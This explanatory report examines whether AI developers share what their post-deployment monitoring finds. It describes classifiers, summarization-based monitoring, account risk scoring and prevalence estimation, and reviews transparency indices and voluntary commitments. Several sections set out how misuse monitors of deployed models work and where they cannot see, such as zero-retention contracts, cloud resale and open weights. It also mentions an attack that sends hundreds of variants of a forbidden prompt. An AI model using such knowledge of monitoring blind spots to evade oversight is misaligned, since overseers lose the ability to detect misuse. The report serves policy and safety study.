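# Do AI developers share what they find when they monitor their deployed systems?

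## What monitoring findings are, and what counts as sharing them

Companies that develop large AI models continue to monitor them after release, which researchers call post-deployment monitoring. They use software to scan users' conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, investigate accounts with unusual activity, and close some of them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring broadly as any type of measurement made after a system is at least partly in operation. Its six categories of monitoring range from whether the system still works to how it affects people on a large scale. Developers write most about misuse, which the report places under security.

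Monitoring findings are what a company learns by monitoring its deployed systems, such as the discovery of a fraud ring that used the model to write letters, the number of accounts the company closed, or an estimate of how common some harm is. Outsiders can seldom learn these things themselves because the developer or its business partners hold the records. A company can in principle share a summary of its findings without exposing its users, because a summary gives an aggregated or anonymised account instead of the raw conversations.

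Governments and researchers want such summaries because tests before release cannot fully predict what happens once people connect a model to other tools and use it in ways nobody tested. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points to industries with longer experience of monitoring. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines across the population, links them to what individual doctors observe, and can then order a new warning label or take a drug off the market. Accident investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in hospitals works best when standard corrective actions follow. These precedents suggest that information from real use makes a product safer when somebody has the power and capacity to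 act on it.

The companies' own findings matter more in AI than in the drug or aviation industries because outsiders have more difficulty tracing harm to the product. A doctor can notice a drug's side effect without the manufacturer's help, and anyone can see that an aircraft has crashed, but the victim of a fraudulent message usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether any model did. The summary itself also has a precedent. Card companies continuously send anonymised payment data to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which publishes it for research (Stein and Dunlop, 2024, *Safe beyond sale*).

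### From a flag to a finding

Monitoring begins with automated checks. The basic tool is the classifier, a program that reads a prompt or a model's answer and assigns it a type of harm or a score. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each a version of its model Claude specially prompted or trained to detect a different harm (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). Simpler checks include hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with a database of known child sexual abuse material, and blocklists, which catch fixed terms. Developers also receive reports from users and other outsiders.

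Monitoring also produces signals about the account as a whole. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, scores customers on how often harmful content turns up, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated attempts to jailbreak a model, or use prompts to get around its safeguards, raise the score. Anthropic compares accounts with typical patterns of use, looks for sudden spikes in activity, and checks its own records against outside threat data. Its investigators also watch hacker forums and social media.

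Some misuse can't be detected from a single message. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes how Anthropic dealt with this in 2024, when it first let Claude operate a computer. One model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models process). Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, from which a model writes a report on everything one user has been doing, sorts that activity into a tier of harm and cites the interactions that a human reviewer should read. Anthropic also instructed the model to flag plainly harmful behaviour that nobody had listed in advance, which is how it caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

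People then review the flagged exchanges. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's trained reviewers read each one together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that rates the overall risk against structured criteria. Users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

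Monitoring leaves a company with flagged conversations, warnings, closed accounts, appeals and case files. Estimating prevalence, the share of users, accounts or conversations that involve a given harm, takes more work because flag counts are unreliable for rare harms. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million involve some harm, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. It will raise about 1,090 flags, about 1,000 of them mistaken. A company that published its flag rate as the rate of harm would overstate the problem about elevenfold. To make a sound estimate, the company needs people to check a sample of the flags, and some idea of what the classifier misses.

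### Procedure, cases, counts and rates

A company that writes about its monitoring can disclose four quite different things. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the company discloses | Invented example | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | "We use classifiers and trained reviewers to detect fraud." | How the company looks for fraud |
| Selected cases | "In March we banned a group that used our model to write fake job offers." | This kind of fraud happened at least once |
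| Counts | "We closed 4,200 accounts for fraud between January and June." | How often the company acted |
| Rates | "In June, about 3 in every 100,000 conversations involved attempted fraud." | How common the fraud was, as far as the company can detect it |

Only cases, counts and rates are findings. A description of procedure is not, because it could be written before the product had any users and would stay true whatever the monitoring found. For example, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, describes the detection tools, six kinds of enforcement action and the route for appeals, but gives no figure for how often OpenAI has used any of them.

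Many documents mix findings and method, so a reader has to sort them sentence by sentence. The article by Sumers and colleagues is nearly all method, but it does report that, apart from the activity of known testers, the most harmful behaviour they had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. That is a finding. It also reports that human raters judged 96% of the short summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred, which measures the quality of the monitoring tool rather than the amount of misuse. Results of tests before release, which developers publish in documents called system cards, are not monitoring findings either.

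A company may also publish some kinds of findings but not others. Anthropic says it monitors traffic partly to learn how common particular harms are, and that it shares its threat investigators' findings in public reports. The article describing this work doesn't give a figure for how common any harm is.

The table orders the kinds of disclosure by how much each reveals about frequency, not by how useful it is. A detailed case can help another company block the same attack, which a rate can't do. Counts are easy to misread. The number of closed accounts rises when misuse spreads, but also when the product gains users, the classifier improves or the rules get stricter. Stein and colleagues list declined requests and account closures among the data that governments could ask for, but warn that a reporting duty might give companies a reason to detect less. Rates correct for user growth, but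 only if the company states the denominator. One fraudster with a thousand conversations may raise the rate per conversation considerably while barely changing the rate per user.

### Who receives the information

A developer can publish a summary for everyone or give one privately to other developers, a government body, an auditor, academic researchers or a business customer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reserved the right to share a private summary of this kind in the version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that was online in April 2026. It could send anonymised classifier metrics, without any prompts or answers, to the companies whose models it sells.

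Companies sometimes share information about one person rather than a summary of many cases. OpenAI does this when it refers a user to the police, or alerts a parent because a teenager shows signs of acute distress. The recipient may need that information urgently, but does not learn from it how many similar cases the company has seen.

How findings are shared matters as well as who receives them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share certain safety information. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities that people often treat as one.

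The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The exchange is generally proactive, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. The information goes one way, after the event, usually because a law or order requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it under time pressure, and the affected company's technical, legal and security teams lead that work. The Forum considers near misses and other early signals that fall below the threshold for a formal report to be part of information sharing.

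The Forum has a stake in this, since its members are among the firms that would have to file incident reports, and the brief argues for narrow definitions of what they must report. The distinction is still useful because it shows where monitoring findings fit badly. A rate of misuse has no triggering event, so a system built to collect incidents will not normally collect it. Outsiders will see rates only if a company volunteers them or a law separately requires them. Public threat reports, in which a developer describes misuse it has stopped, do not perfectly fit information sharing either, since the public receives them and sends nothing back.

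### What a developer is able to see

Developers can share only what they see, and they differ greatly in how much they see. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it (runs it for users) and provides the application, so the conversations pass through its own systems. When another business builds a product on the model, as the language-learning company Duolingo did with GPT-4, the host still processes the text. But Stein and colleagues point out that application makers and their users often expect the host to respect their privacy. The developer may then have little idea what its model is doing unless the business that deployed it monitors use and passes the information back. Rao and colleagues list this "immature information sharing ecosystem" among the gaps in the field.

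When a developer's model is sold through a cloud provider, the developer may see even less of how it is used, depending on the contract. If a customer uses an OpenAI model sold by Azure, Microsoft does not share the prompts or answers with OpenAI. Microsoft employees carry out any human review, and customers with special approval can have that review switched off. For Claude on Azure, however, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, according to Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, except for some customers with a temporary exemption. AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag, and Anthropic does not receive the retained text.

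Business customers who buy directly from a developer have often insisted on zero data retention, meaning the developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. This makes it harder to detect misuse that shows only across many requests. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attack that sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through.

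Many regulated businesses found that hard to accept, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since designed compromises. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can see the full alert and decide whether to share more. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan, intended to roll out in phases from autumn 2026, under which the data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account. Flags go straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. OpenAI could still count alerts by type, but neither company could write a detailed case study of misuse at such a customer without the customer's help. A rate that a company publishes for its consumer chatbot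 may therefore reveal very little about business use.

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, see the least of how their models are used. Users can remove the filters that come with such a model, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these models generally cannot be monitored centrally. To show the scale, they cite OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from a single site. A cloud company that hosts the model could still watch for misuse, though AWS exempts gpt-oss-120b from the retention rule it applies to OpenAI's closed models. The developer has no logs from copies on private machines with which to produce a finding.

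## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: scores for disclosure after release

Since 2023, a group of university researchers has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products are built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition, released in December 2025, and the first to include a separate set of questions about monitoring after release. The scores are good evidence of what companies will put in writing, but much weaker evidence that any company shares its findings, because a company can earn most of the relevant points by describing a policy or stating that it has no data.

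### How the researchers score a company

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Each comes with notes on what counts as a sufficient answer and an invented example of one. A company gets one point or none per indicator, for a total score out of 100. There are 34 indicators about the resources that go into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 about the model itself and its release, and 36 about what happens after release.

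In April 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven of them (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) each agreed to write a report on their own flagship model. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six more that they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The other ten have no score. They include Microsoft, which declined. This leaves a gap here because Microsoft monitors how its cloud customers use OpenAI's models.

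Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 answers. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to first reply, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by nearly 10 points, though AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

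A score therefore depends partly on how much work a company puts into reporting. Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as high as those that companies wrote, mainly because a company can use its own report to reveal things it had never published. Companies that wrote no report may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked this on six indicators that a company can meet only with information that is already public, such as its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5.

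For the six companies without their own reports, the researchers also used an AI agent to search for information. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, but it overlooked material they had found on 8. It did best on the indicators about what happens after release, perhaps because companies scatter this information over many web pages. If specialists can miss a disclosure after weeks of searching, few other people are likely to find it.

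### Scores for monitoring, usage data and impact

Three groups of indicators come closest to covering what developers find through monitoring. The seven indicators on post-deployment monitoring cover rewards for finding flaws in the model, a process for reporting them, legal protection for researchers, security incidents, misuse incidents, work with governments, and user feedback. The five on usage data cover where the company can see usage, how much there is, what people use the model for, where they live, and how the company deletes their data. The seven on impact cover the products built on the model, their users, the largest business and government customers, and the model's benefits.

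| Company | Who wrote the report | Monitoring (of 7) | Usage data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Company | 7 | 4 | 6 | 95 |
| Writer | Company | 6 | 5 | 6 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Company | 5 | 1 | 5 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Researchers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 46 |
| Google | Company | 3 | 0 | 2 | 41 |
| Amazon | Company | 4 | 1 | 0 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Company | 5 | 1 | 1 | 35 |
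| DeepSeek | Researchers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Meta | Company | 2 | 0 | 1 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Researchers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Mistral | Researchers | 3 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Researchers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| xAI | Researchers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Average | | 43% | 25% | 29% | 41 |

Companies seldom disclose how people use their models, but they do much better on questions about their rules. They average 69% on the indicators about usage policies and 75% on those about safeguards for the businesses and developers who build on their models. All 13 publish a list of permitted and prohibited uses.

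The index's impact group includes an indicator for a model's benefits but none for its harms. No indicator anywhere in the index covers how common any kind of misuse is, so a company could score 100 without publishing any misuse rates.

IBM scores all seven points on monitoring, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI score none. The zeros for the two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, call for some caution. A Chinese-speaking researcher did an extra round of searching for them, but the researchers all work in the United States and acknowledge that some of their questions may reflect American assumptions. For example, Chinese companies may work with their government in ways that the indicators do not capture.

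Wan and colleagues think that companies' own choices explain most of the variation in disclosure after release, since some companies disclose a lot despite little pressure to do so. The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which bear some of the risk when they build on a model and may demand more information about it than consumers do. The members of the Frontier Model Forum all score near the middle, except Microsoft, which was not scored. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

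The argument from choice is convincing for training data, where IBM published figures that nearly every other company withheld. It is less convincing for usage data and monitoring, because IBM and Writer earned most of their points in those areas without publishing any figures.

### What it takes to earn a point

Five of the indicators bear most directly on monitoring findings.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Must the company publish a finding? |
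|---|---|---|
| Misuse incidents | Stating how to report misuse, how quickly the company responds, and when and whether it discloses the results | No |
| Security incidents | Stating the same three things about attacks such as data breaches | No |
| Enforcement statistics | Publishing counts of violations or of actions taken under the usage policy | Yes, unless it says it does not enforce the policy |
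| Classification of usage data | Releasing a representative, anonymised dataset that sorts queries into categories | Yes, unless it says it has no usage data |
| User feedback | Stating how users can send feedback and summarising what they send | Yes, according to the definition |

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which hosts the index, publishes the companies' answers with the scorers' reasons. In CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM earned the misuse point by submitting a policy for its open-weight Granite models. The policy covers "critical" misuse, meaning misuse that causes material harm in the real world, and IBM's executives decide what is material. The company tries to respond within 48 hours and may then disclose the incident if the security specialist in charge recommends it. IBM received the point without mentioning any actual incident.

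IBM got another monitoring point for stating that it does not work with any government on evaluating Granite after release. It earned its points for security incidents, flaw reporting and legal protection of researchers by disclosing policies. Only its answer on user feedback contains something IBM learned from people using its models, and that finding is unrelated to misuse. Users mainly report bugs in configuration files and problems with chat templates, or ask for features such as more languages.

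IBM, the only company with full marks for post-deployment monitoring, earned three of its four points on usage data by saying that it has no such data. Its contracts bar it from seeing how customers use its models, even on watsonx.ai, which IBM owns and runs. IBM also says that it "does not monitor or log foundation model input" there, though customers can switch on monitoring for themselves.

However, the scorers gave IBM zero for enforcement statistics because a policy was not enough to earn the point. IBM described how it enforces its rules, which includes suspending customers who break them, but acknowledged that it publishes no figures.

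Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, did almost as well. When the researchers asked how much people use its model, what they use it for and in which countries, Writer answered each question with "No disclosure to company" and earned the point for each. In the same document, Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company says its platform has about 40,000 monthly active users and roughly three quarters of its usage comes from enterprises. It also mentions having "broad use case data and usage analytics" about customers who build their own products on the model. Writer evidently knows something about usage, even if it lacks the detail the indicators require.

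The company Writer earned the misuse point even though it says it does not currently publish incident reports. Users can flag a bad answer, and a team reviews it within 30 days. The scorers decided that this met all three requirements, presumably because Writer had stated "whether" it discloses results by saying that it doesn't. Writer also earned the feedback point by listing channels for complaints, although the definition calls for a summary of what users said and Writer gave none.

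IBM and Writer each have 11 of the 12 points available for monitoring and usage data. Of these 22 points, only IBM's feedback point reflects a finding from use. The 13 companies together earned 16 points for usage data, and IBM and Writer earned seven of them by saying that they lacked the data. Without those seven, the average score for usage data would be 14% instead of 25%. Wan and colleagues write that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, yet both IBM and Writer have the point for amount of usage.

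The rule that produces these results is defensible, because a company can't publish information it doesn't have and policymakers benefit from knowing where information is missing. Wan and colleagues adopted it partly after talking to companies, some of which would have needed data from a cloud provider to answer. A regulator can learn something useful from IBM's answers: IBM cannot say how its customers use Granite, and somebody else would have to collect the data.

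But the rule distorts comparisons between companies, because it makes the scores for usage data favour some of those with the least to disclose. A business supplier whose contracts keep it from seeing usage can earn points by saying so. OpenAI and Google run consumer chatbots and hold vast records of their use, so they can earn the same points only by disclosing information. OpenAI has one of the five points for usage data, for its policy on deleting data, and Google has none.

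### Findings that earn no points

The index can also miss findings that a company has published. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the scorers gave Anthropic no point for misuse incidents. Yet Anthropic had published case studies of misuse in its threat reports of March, August and November 2025, as it notes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The most likely explanation is that case studies do not cover how an outsider can report misuse or how soon the company will reply. Writer scored higher than Anthropic on this indicator, although it publishes no incident reports.

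OpenAI can't have the misuse point either, because Anthropic lacks it and, according to Wan and colleagues, matched every point that OpenAI earned except those for rewarding people who find flaws and for deleting data. Including the four companies with no monitoring points, at least six of the 13 have no point for misuse incidents. That count is a poor measure of how many of them had published cases.

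Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had published considerably more than Anthropic about effects on users' mental health, which the index has no indicator for. They also single out Anthropic's studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic has three of the five points for usage data, and only IBM and Writer have more.

Enforcement statistics are the best test of disclosure among the five indicators, because a company that enforces its policy must also publish numbers to earn the point. Anthropic did so, and was the only company to earn every point for its usage policy. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the kind of figure the indicator requires, reporting that Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. This figure is a count, not a rate, and it is newer than the evidence behind the score, because the researchers had finished gathering and checking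 answers before that period ended.

The scores alone could make a company seem to share more or less of its findings than it does, so a reader also has to look at the company's answers and its other publications.

### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The companies, the indicators and the way of gathering answers all changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and only part of the 17-point drop comes from companies that the researchers scored in both years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports the drop as a decline in transparency after the previous year's improvement.

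Nine companies appear in both editions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2, while AI21 Labs lost fewer than 10, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The nine companies' average score fell by 5 or 6 points, about a third of the total decline.

Most of the rest of the drop comes from four companies new to the index, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. They average 21.5 points, and without them the 2025 average would have been 49. The remaining 3 points or so come from the loss of five of the 14 developers covered in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Those five had scored somewhat better than the others.

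Even the smaller fall among the nine is hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote most of the test. They kept only 9 of the 100 indicators the same, derived 36 from older ones and wrote 55 from scratch. Many of the changes made points harder to earn. In 2024, a company earned one point for any clear description of what its model could do, while in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. Nobody has rescored the 2024 answers under the 2025 rules, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall comes from a harder test.

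All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write one fell from 74% to 30%. Reports compiled by researchers tend to score lower, which could explain part of the sharp drop in Mistral's score. The fall in participation is also a sign of declining openness.

Some companies did become more secretive. On indicators that had not changed, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that British lawmakers criticised Google for publishing its Gemini 2.5 documents late.

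One of the losses concerned monitoring procedure. For the 2024 edition, OpenAI relied on the GPT-4 system card, which described how reviewers and classifiers caught violations, how the company warned, suspended or banned users, and how it investigated unusual traffic. The system card for o3, its flagship model in the 2025 edition, contains very little about enforcement. OpenAI has since described its enforcement on its content moderation page.

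The index does not yet show a trend in how much companies share of their monitoring findings, because most of the relevant indicators were new in 2025. These include all the monitoring indicators, the indicator for enforcement statistics, four of the five usage-data indicators and six of the seven impact indicators. The fall in the average score is therefore no evidence that companies share fewer findings than they used to. A second round of scores on the same indicators would allow a comparison, but in July 2026 the project's website still presented the December 2025 edition as its latest. That edition scored the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, including Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced.

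## Other reviews of what companies disclose

Besides the Foundation Model Transparency Index, several reviews have examined what companies disclose in their public documents. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) comes closest to covering monitoring findings. The non-profit, which works with technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to judge how well 13 developers document the effects of their foundation models. It concluded that the leading developers had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and breaches of their usage policies, while the rest had made only limited progress. The public still does not know how common most kinds of misuse are.

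### Progress on incidents and policy violations

Nine of the 13 developers in the review also appear in the 2025 index. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the other four as the Allen Institute for AI, Cohere, Microsoft and Stability AI. The review leaves out xAI, which the index includes.

Partnership on AI looked at four practices, which it broke down into 19 processes. For each practice, it separately rated the progress that "practice leaders" and the rest of the field had made between 2025 and 2026.

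| Practice | Practice leaders | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on how people use the models | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enable and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and disclose policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two ratings because Partnership on AI's web page gives the results twice, once with "limited" and once with "moderate". The page's main findings include a remark that the rest of the field often lags behind, which fits "limited" better but does not establish which rating is correct. The ratings for incidents and policy violations are the same in both versions.

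These ratings are hard to translate into a number of companies, because the web page does not identify the practice leaders or define how much a company has to publish before its progress counts as moderate. A developer that published nothing in 2024 and a little in 2025 has made progress but may still disclose very little.

The first edition, Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, used a clearer scale. It reviewed 12 developers as of November 2024 and counted how many had adopted each of 18 processes. It rated adoption "none" if no developer had adopted a process, "low" for one to three developers or a few partial attempts, "medium" for four to six, and "high" for seven or more.

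Pratt and Tanjaya found medium evidence that developers monitor for incidents and policy violations, but "low evidence of organizations sharing summaries of findings from monitoring". They noted, for example, that Microsoft detects and acts on policy violations but does not disclose summaries of them. They also found that no developer systematically reported AI incidents to a third party.

Even the low rating for summaries seems too high given the examples in the annex. One example is Anthropic's October 2024 commitment to publish summaries of reports on its safeguards and to periodically release information about possible breaches of its own safety policy. It had released none of this by November. The other is OpenAI's status page, which lists technical problems such as outages. Neither gives the public any information about misuse, and the rating would have been "none" if it were based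 on these two examples alone. However, the annex is not a complete list, and it includes no threat reports.

Pratt and Tanjaya's medium rating for summarising user feedback has a similar problem. Most of their examples are public forums where users post comments, such as discussion pages on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and they acknowledged that developers do not typically write summaries themselves.

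The choice of developers also lowered the ratings. Seven of the 12 models were open, so their developers had a limited view of how people used them. If only the five developers of closed models had published summaries of their findings, the rating would have been no higher than medium. This excuses the low ratings only partly at best, because some developers of open models also run services that they monitor. Mistral and Microsoft are among the review's examples.

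Some of the companies under review helped shape Partnership on AI's review. Staff from the Allen Institute for AI, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft belonged to the working group that discussed the practices and commented on the draft, though Partnership on AI had the final say. Partnership on AI also asked all 12 developers to check the facts and add information, but Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI did not respond. Pratt and Tanjaya did not rate the quality of the practices they found, so a company with crude monitoring could get the same credit as one with an excellent system.

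The two editions cannot show precisely how much has changed. Ten developers appear in both, but the 2026 edition adds Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek and omits Inflection and BigCode, an open research project. The first edition rated how many developers had adopted a process, and the second rated progress on whole practices. In the first edition, the practice of reporting incidents and violations included monitoring for them, so a company could improve on that practice just by describing its monitoring better.

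Some of the progress is surely real. Anthropic published three threat reports in 2025, after the period the first edition covered. But the clearest improvement is in information about ordinary use. In November 2024, few developers published statistics on what people did with their models, and Pratt and Tanjaya treated Anthropic's early analyses as an example for others to build on. By 2026, Partnership on AI considered the leaders' progress significant.

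### How common misuse is

Partnership on AI found that developers report child sexual abuse material, whether users upload it or generate it with AI, but that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Child sexual abuse material is an exception partly because US law requires companies to report any they find. The number of reports still does not give the rate of this misuse.

Pratt and Tanjaya explain that prevalence figures would help policymakers judge how likely a harm is and write rules in proportion to it. For example, developers could publish the number or percentage of prompts that produced sexual images of people without their consent.

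Developers have shown that they can produce figures like these. According to Partnership on AI, the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, and companies that host their own models can study usage without compromising privacy. A company that can estimate what share of conversations concern programming could in principle do the same for fraud. The fraud estimate would be less reliable, partly because fraudsters try to hide their activity. That is a reason to publish the estimate with a margin of error, but it does not explain why companies publish none.

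Security problems get more attention than other harms. Partnership on AI found that companies voluntarily report some security incidents, publicly or privately, which helps others detect threats faster. Broader harms to users and society often go unreported. Developers also put more effort into collecting feedback about security risks than about other safety concerns.

Even if more companies published figures, outsiders would struggle to compare them, because there are no common rules on what to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) examines the definitions, categories and reporting rules that regulators and independent groups have proposed for AI incidents, and surveys companies' monitoring policies. It concludes that the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting is a significant gap.

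The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm. Much of what developers find through monitoring is misuse that they stopped, perhaps before anyone was hurt. Under the OECD's definition, a developer could leave out many of these cases.

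Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. If two companies each blocked the same scam a thousand times, one could honestly report a single incident and the other a thousand. Mature high-risk industries routinely record near misses as well as accidents, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing this in AI.

### Credit for joining a forum

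Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Trust and safety is the industry's term for work against abuse of its products, so this commitment covers much of what monitoring can reveal.

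*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) was the first comprehensive check on whether companies had kept these commitments. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on public documents up to the end of 2024. The scores are now out of date, and they predate the Frontier Model Forum's agreement on information sharing.

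The companies averaged 53% on information sharing. This average combines four very different results, so it does not show that about half of the promised sharing took place.

| What the company had to show | Companies that earned the point (of 16) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| It shares non-public information with other companies | 9 | For Amazon and Anthropic, membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
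| Its forum shares information on risks | 7 | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 | Agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test models |

All 16 companies earned the first point by joining a consortium that NIST set up. The point is fair, since the companies had promised only to establish or join a forum, and a forum that develops shared standards meets that promise. But Wang and colleagues were not convinced that consortium members exchange information about risks, or that companies use the consortium to give the government non-public information. Without this indicator, the average score for information sharing falls from 53% to 37.5%.

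Companies also earned many of the remaining points by belonging to groups. Amazon earned two through the Frontier Model Forum, one for sharing with other companies and one because the Forum shares information on risks. With its consortium membership, this gave Amazon 75% for information sharing, although the scorers cited no particular information that it had passed on. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which also belong to both groups, scored 75% as well.

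Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing with the government, which gave them full marks. Their agreements gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models to assess the risks. A government can learn what a model is capable of by testing it, but not what the company has seen its users do with it. The points therefore don't show that either company gave the government its monitoring findings.

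Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for information sharing only if they found evidence of sharing beyond public disclosure. Meta argued that it had kept its promise to share information by releasing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting, a separate commitment. By the same logic, even a very detailed public threat report would not have counted as information sharing.

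The scorers often had to decide what a promise meant. Two of them scored every company independently and initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores, a lower rate than in the 2025 index, whose researchers had written their own questions. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. For example, a promise to "work toward information sharing" sets no minimum or deadline, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken it.

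### What happens to reports from outsiders

Developers also learn about problems from people outside the company. Automated monitoring misses some failures, and Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Outside researchers and users can report flaws, such as new jailbreaks, to developers through online forms or by email.

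*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers who receive such reports. They found that recipients rarely pass reports on to others who might need them, and that AI developers in particular share little with each other.

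This matters most when the same flaw affects models from several companies. If only one developer hears about it, the others remain exposed. Whoever finds the flaw has to contact each company separately, and each asks for different details. The 12 forms range from seven fields, in one of OpenAI's, to 53, in the one from the US research organisation MITRE. Some researchers post what they have found on social media instead, where attackers can read it too.

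The rules of the reporting systems are more open than this suggests. Eight of the 12 systems have some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, and nine allow public disclosure. Anthropic's and Google's systems do both, as does one of OpenAI's two. But a company can allow a researcher to publish a flaw without ever publishing one itself, and a rule that allows coordination does not show how many reports a company has passed to a competitor.

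Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting system that lets a researcher send one standard report to several developers, security organisations and databases at once. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the organisations that worked with them on it. The system could spread knowledge of flaws without requiring any developer to forward a report to a rival, but it would not reveal anything that only the developers know.

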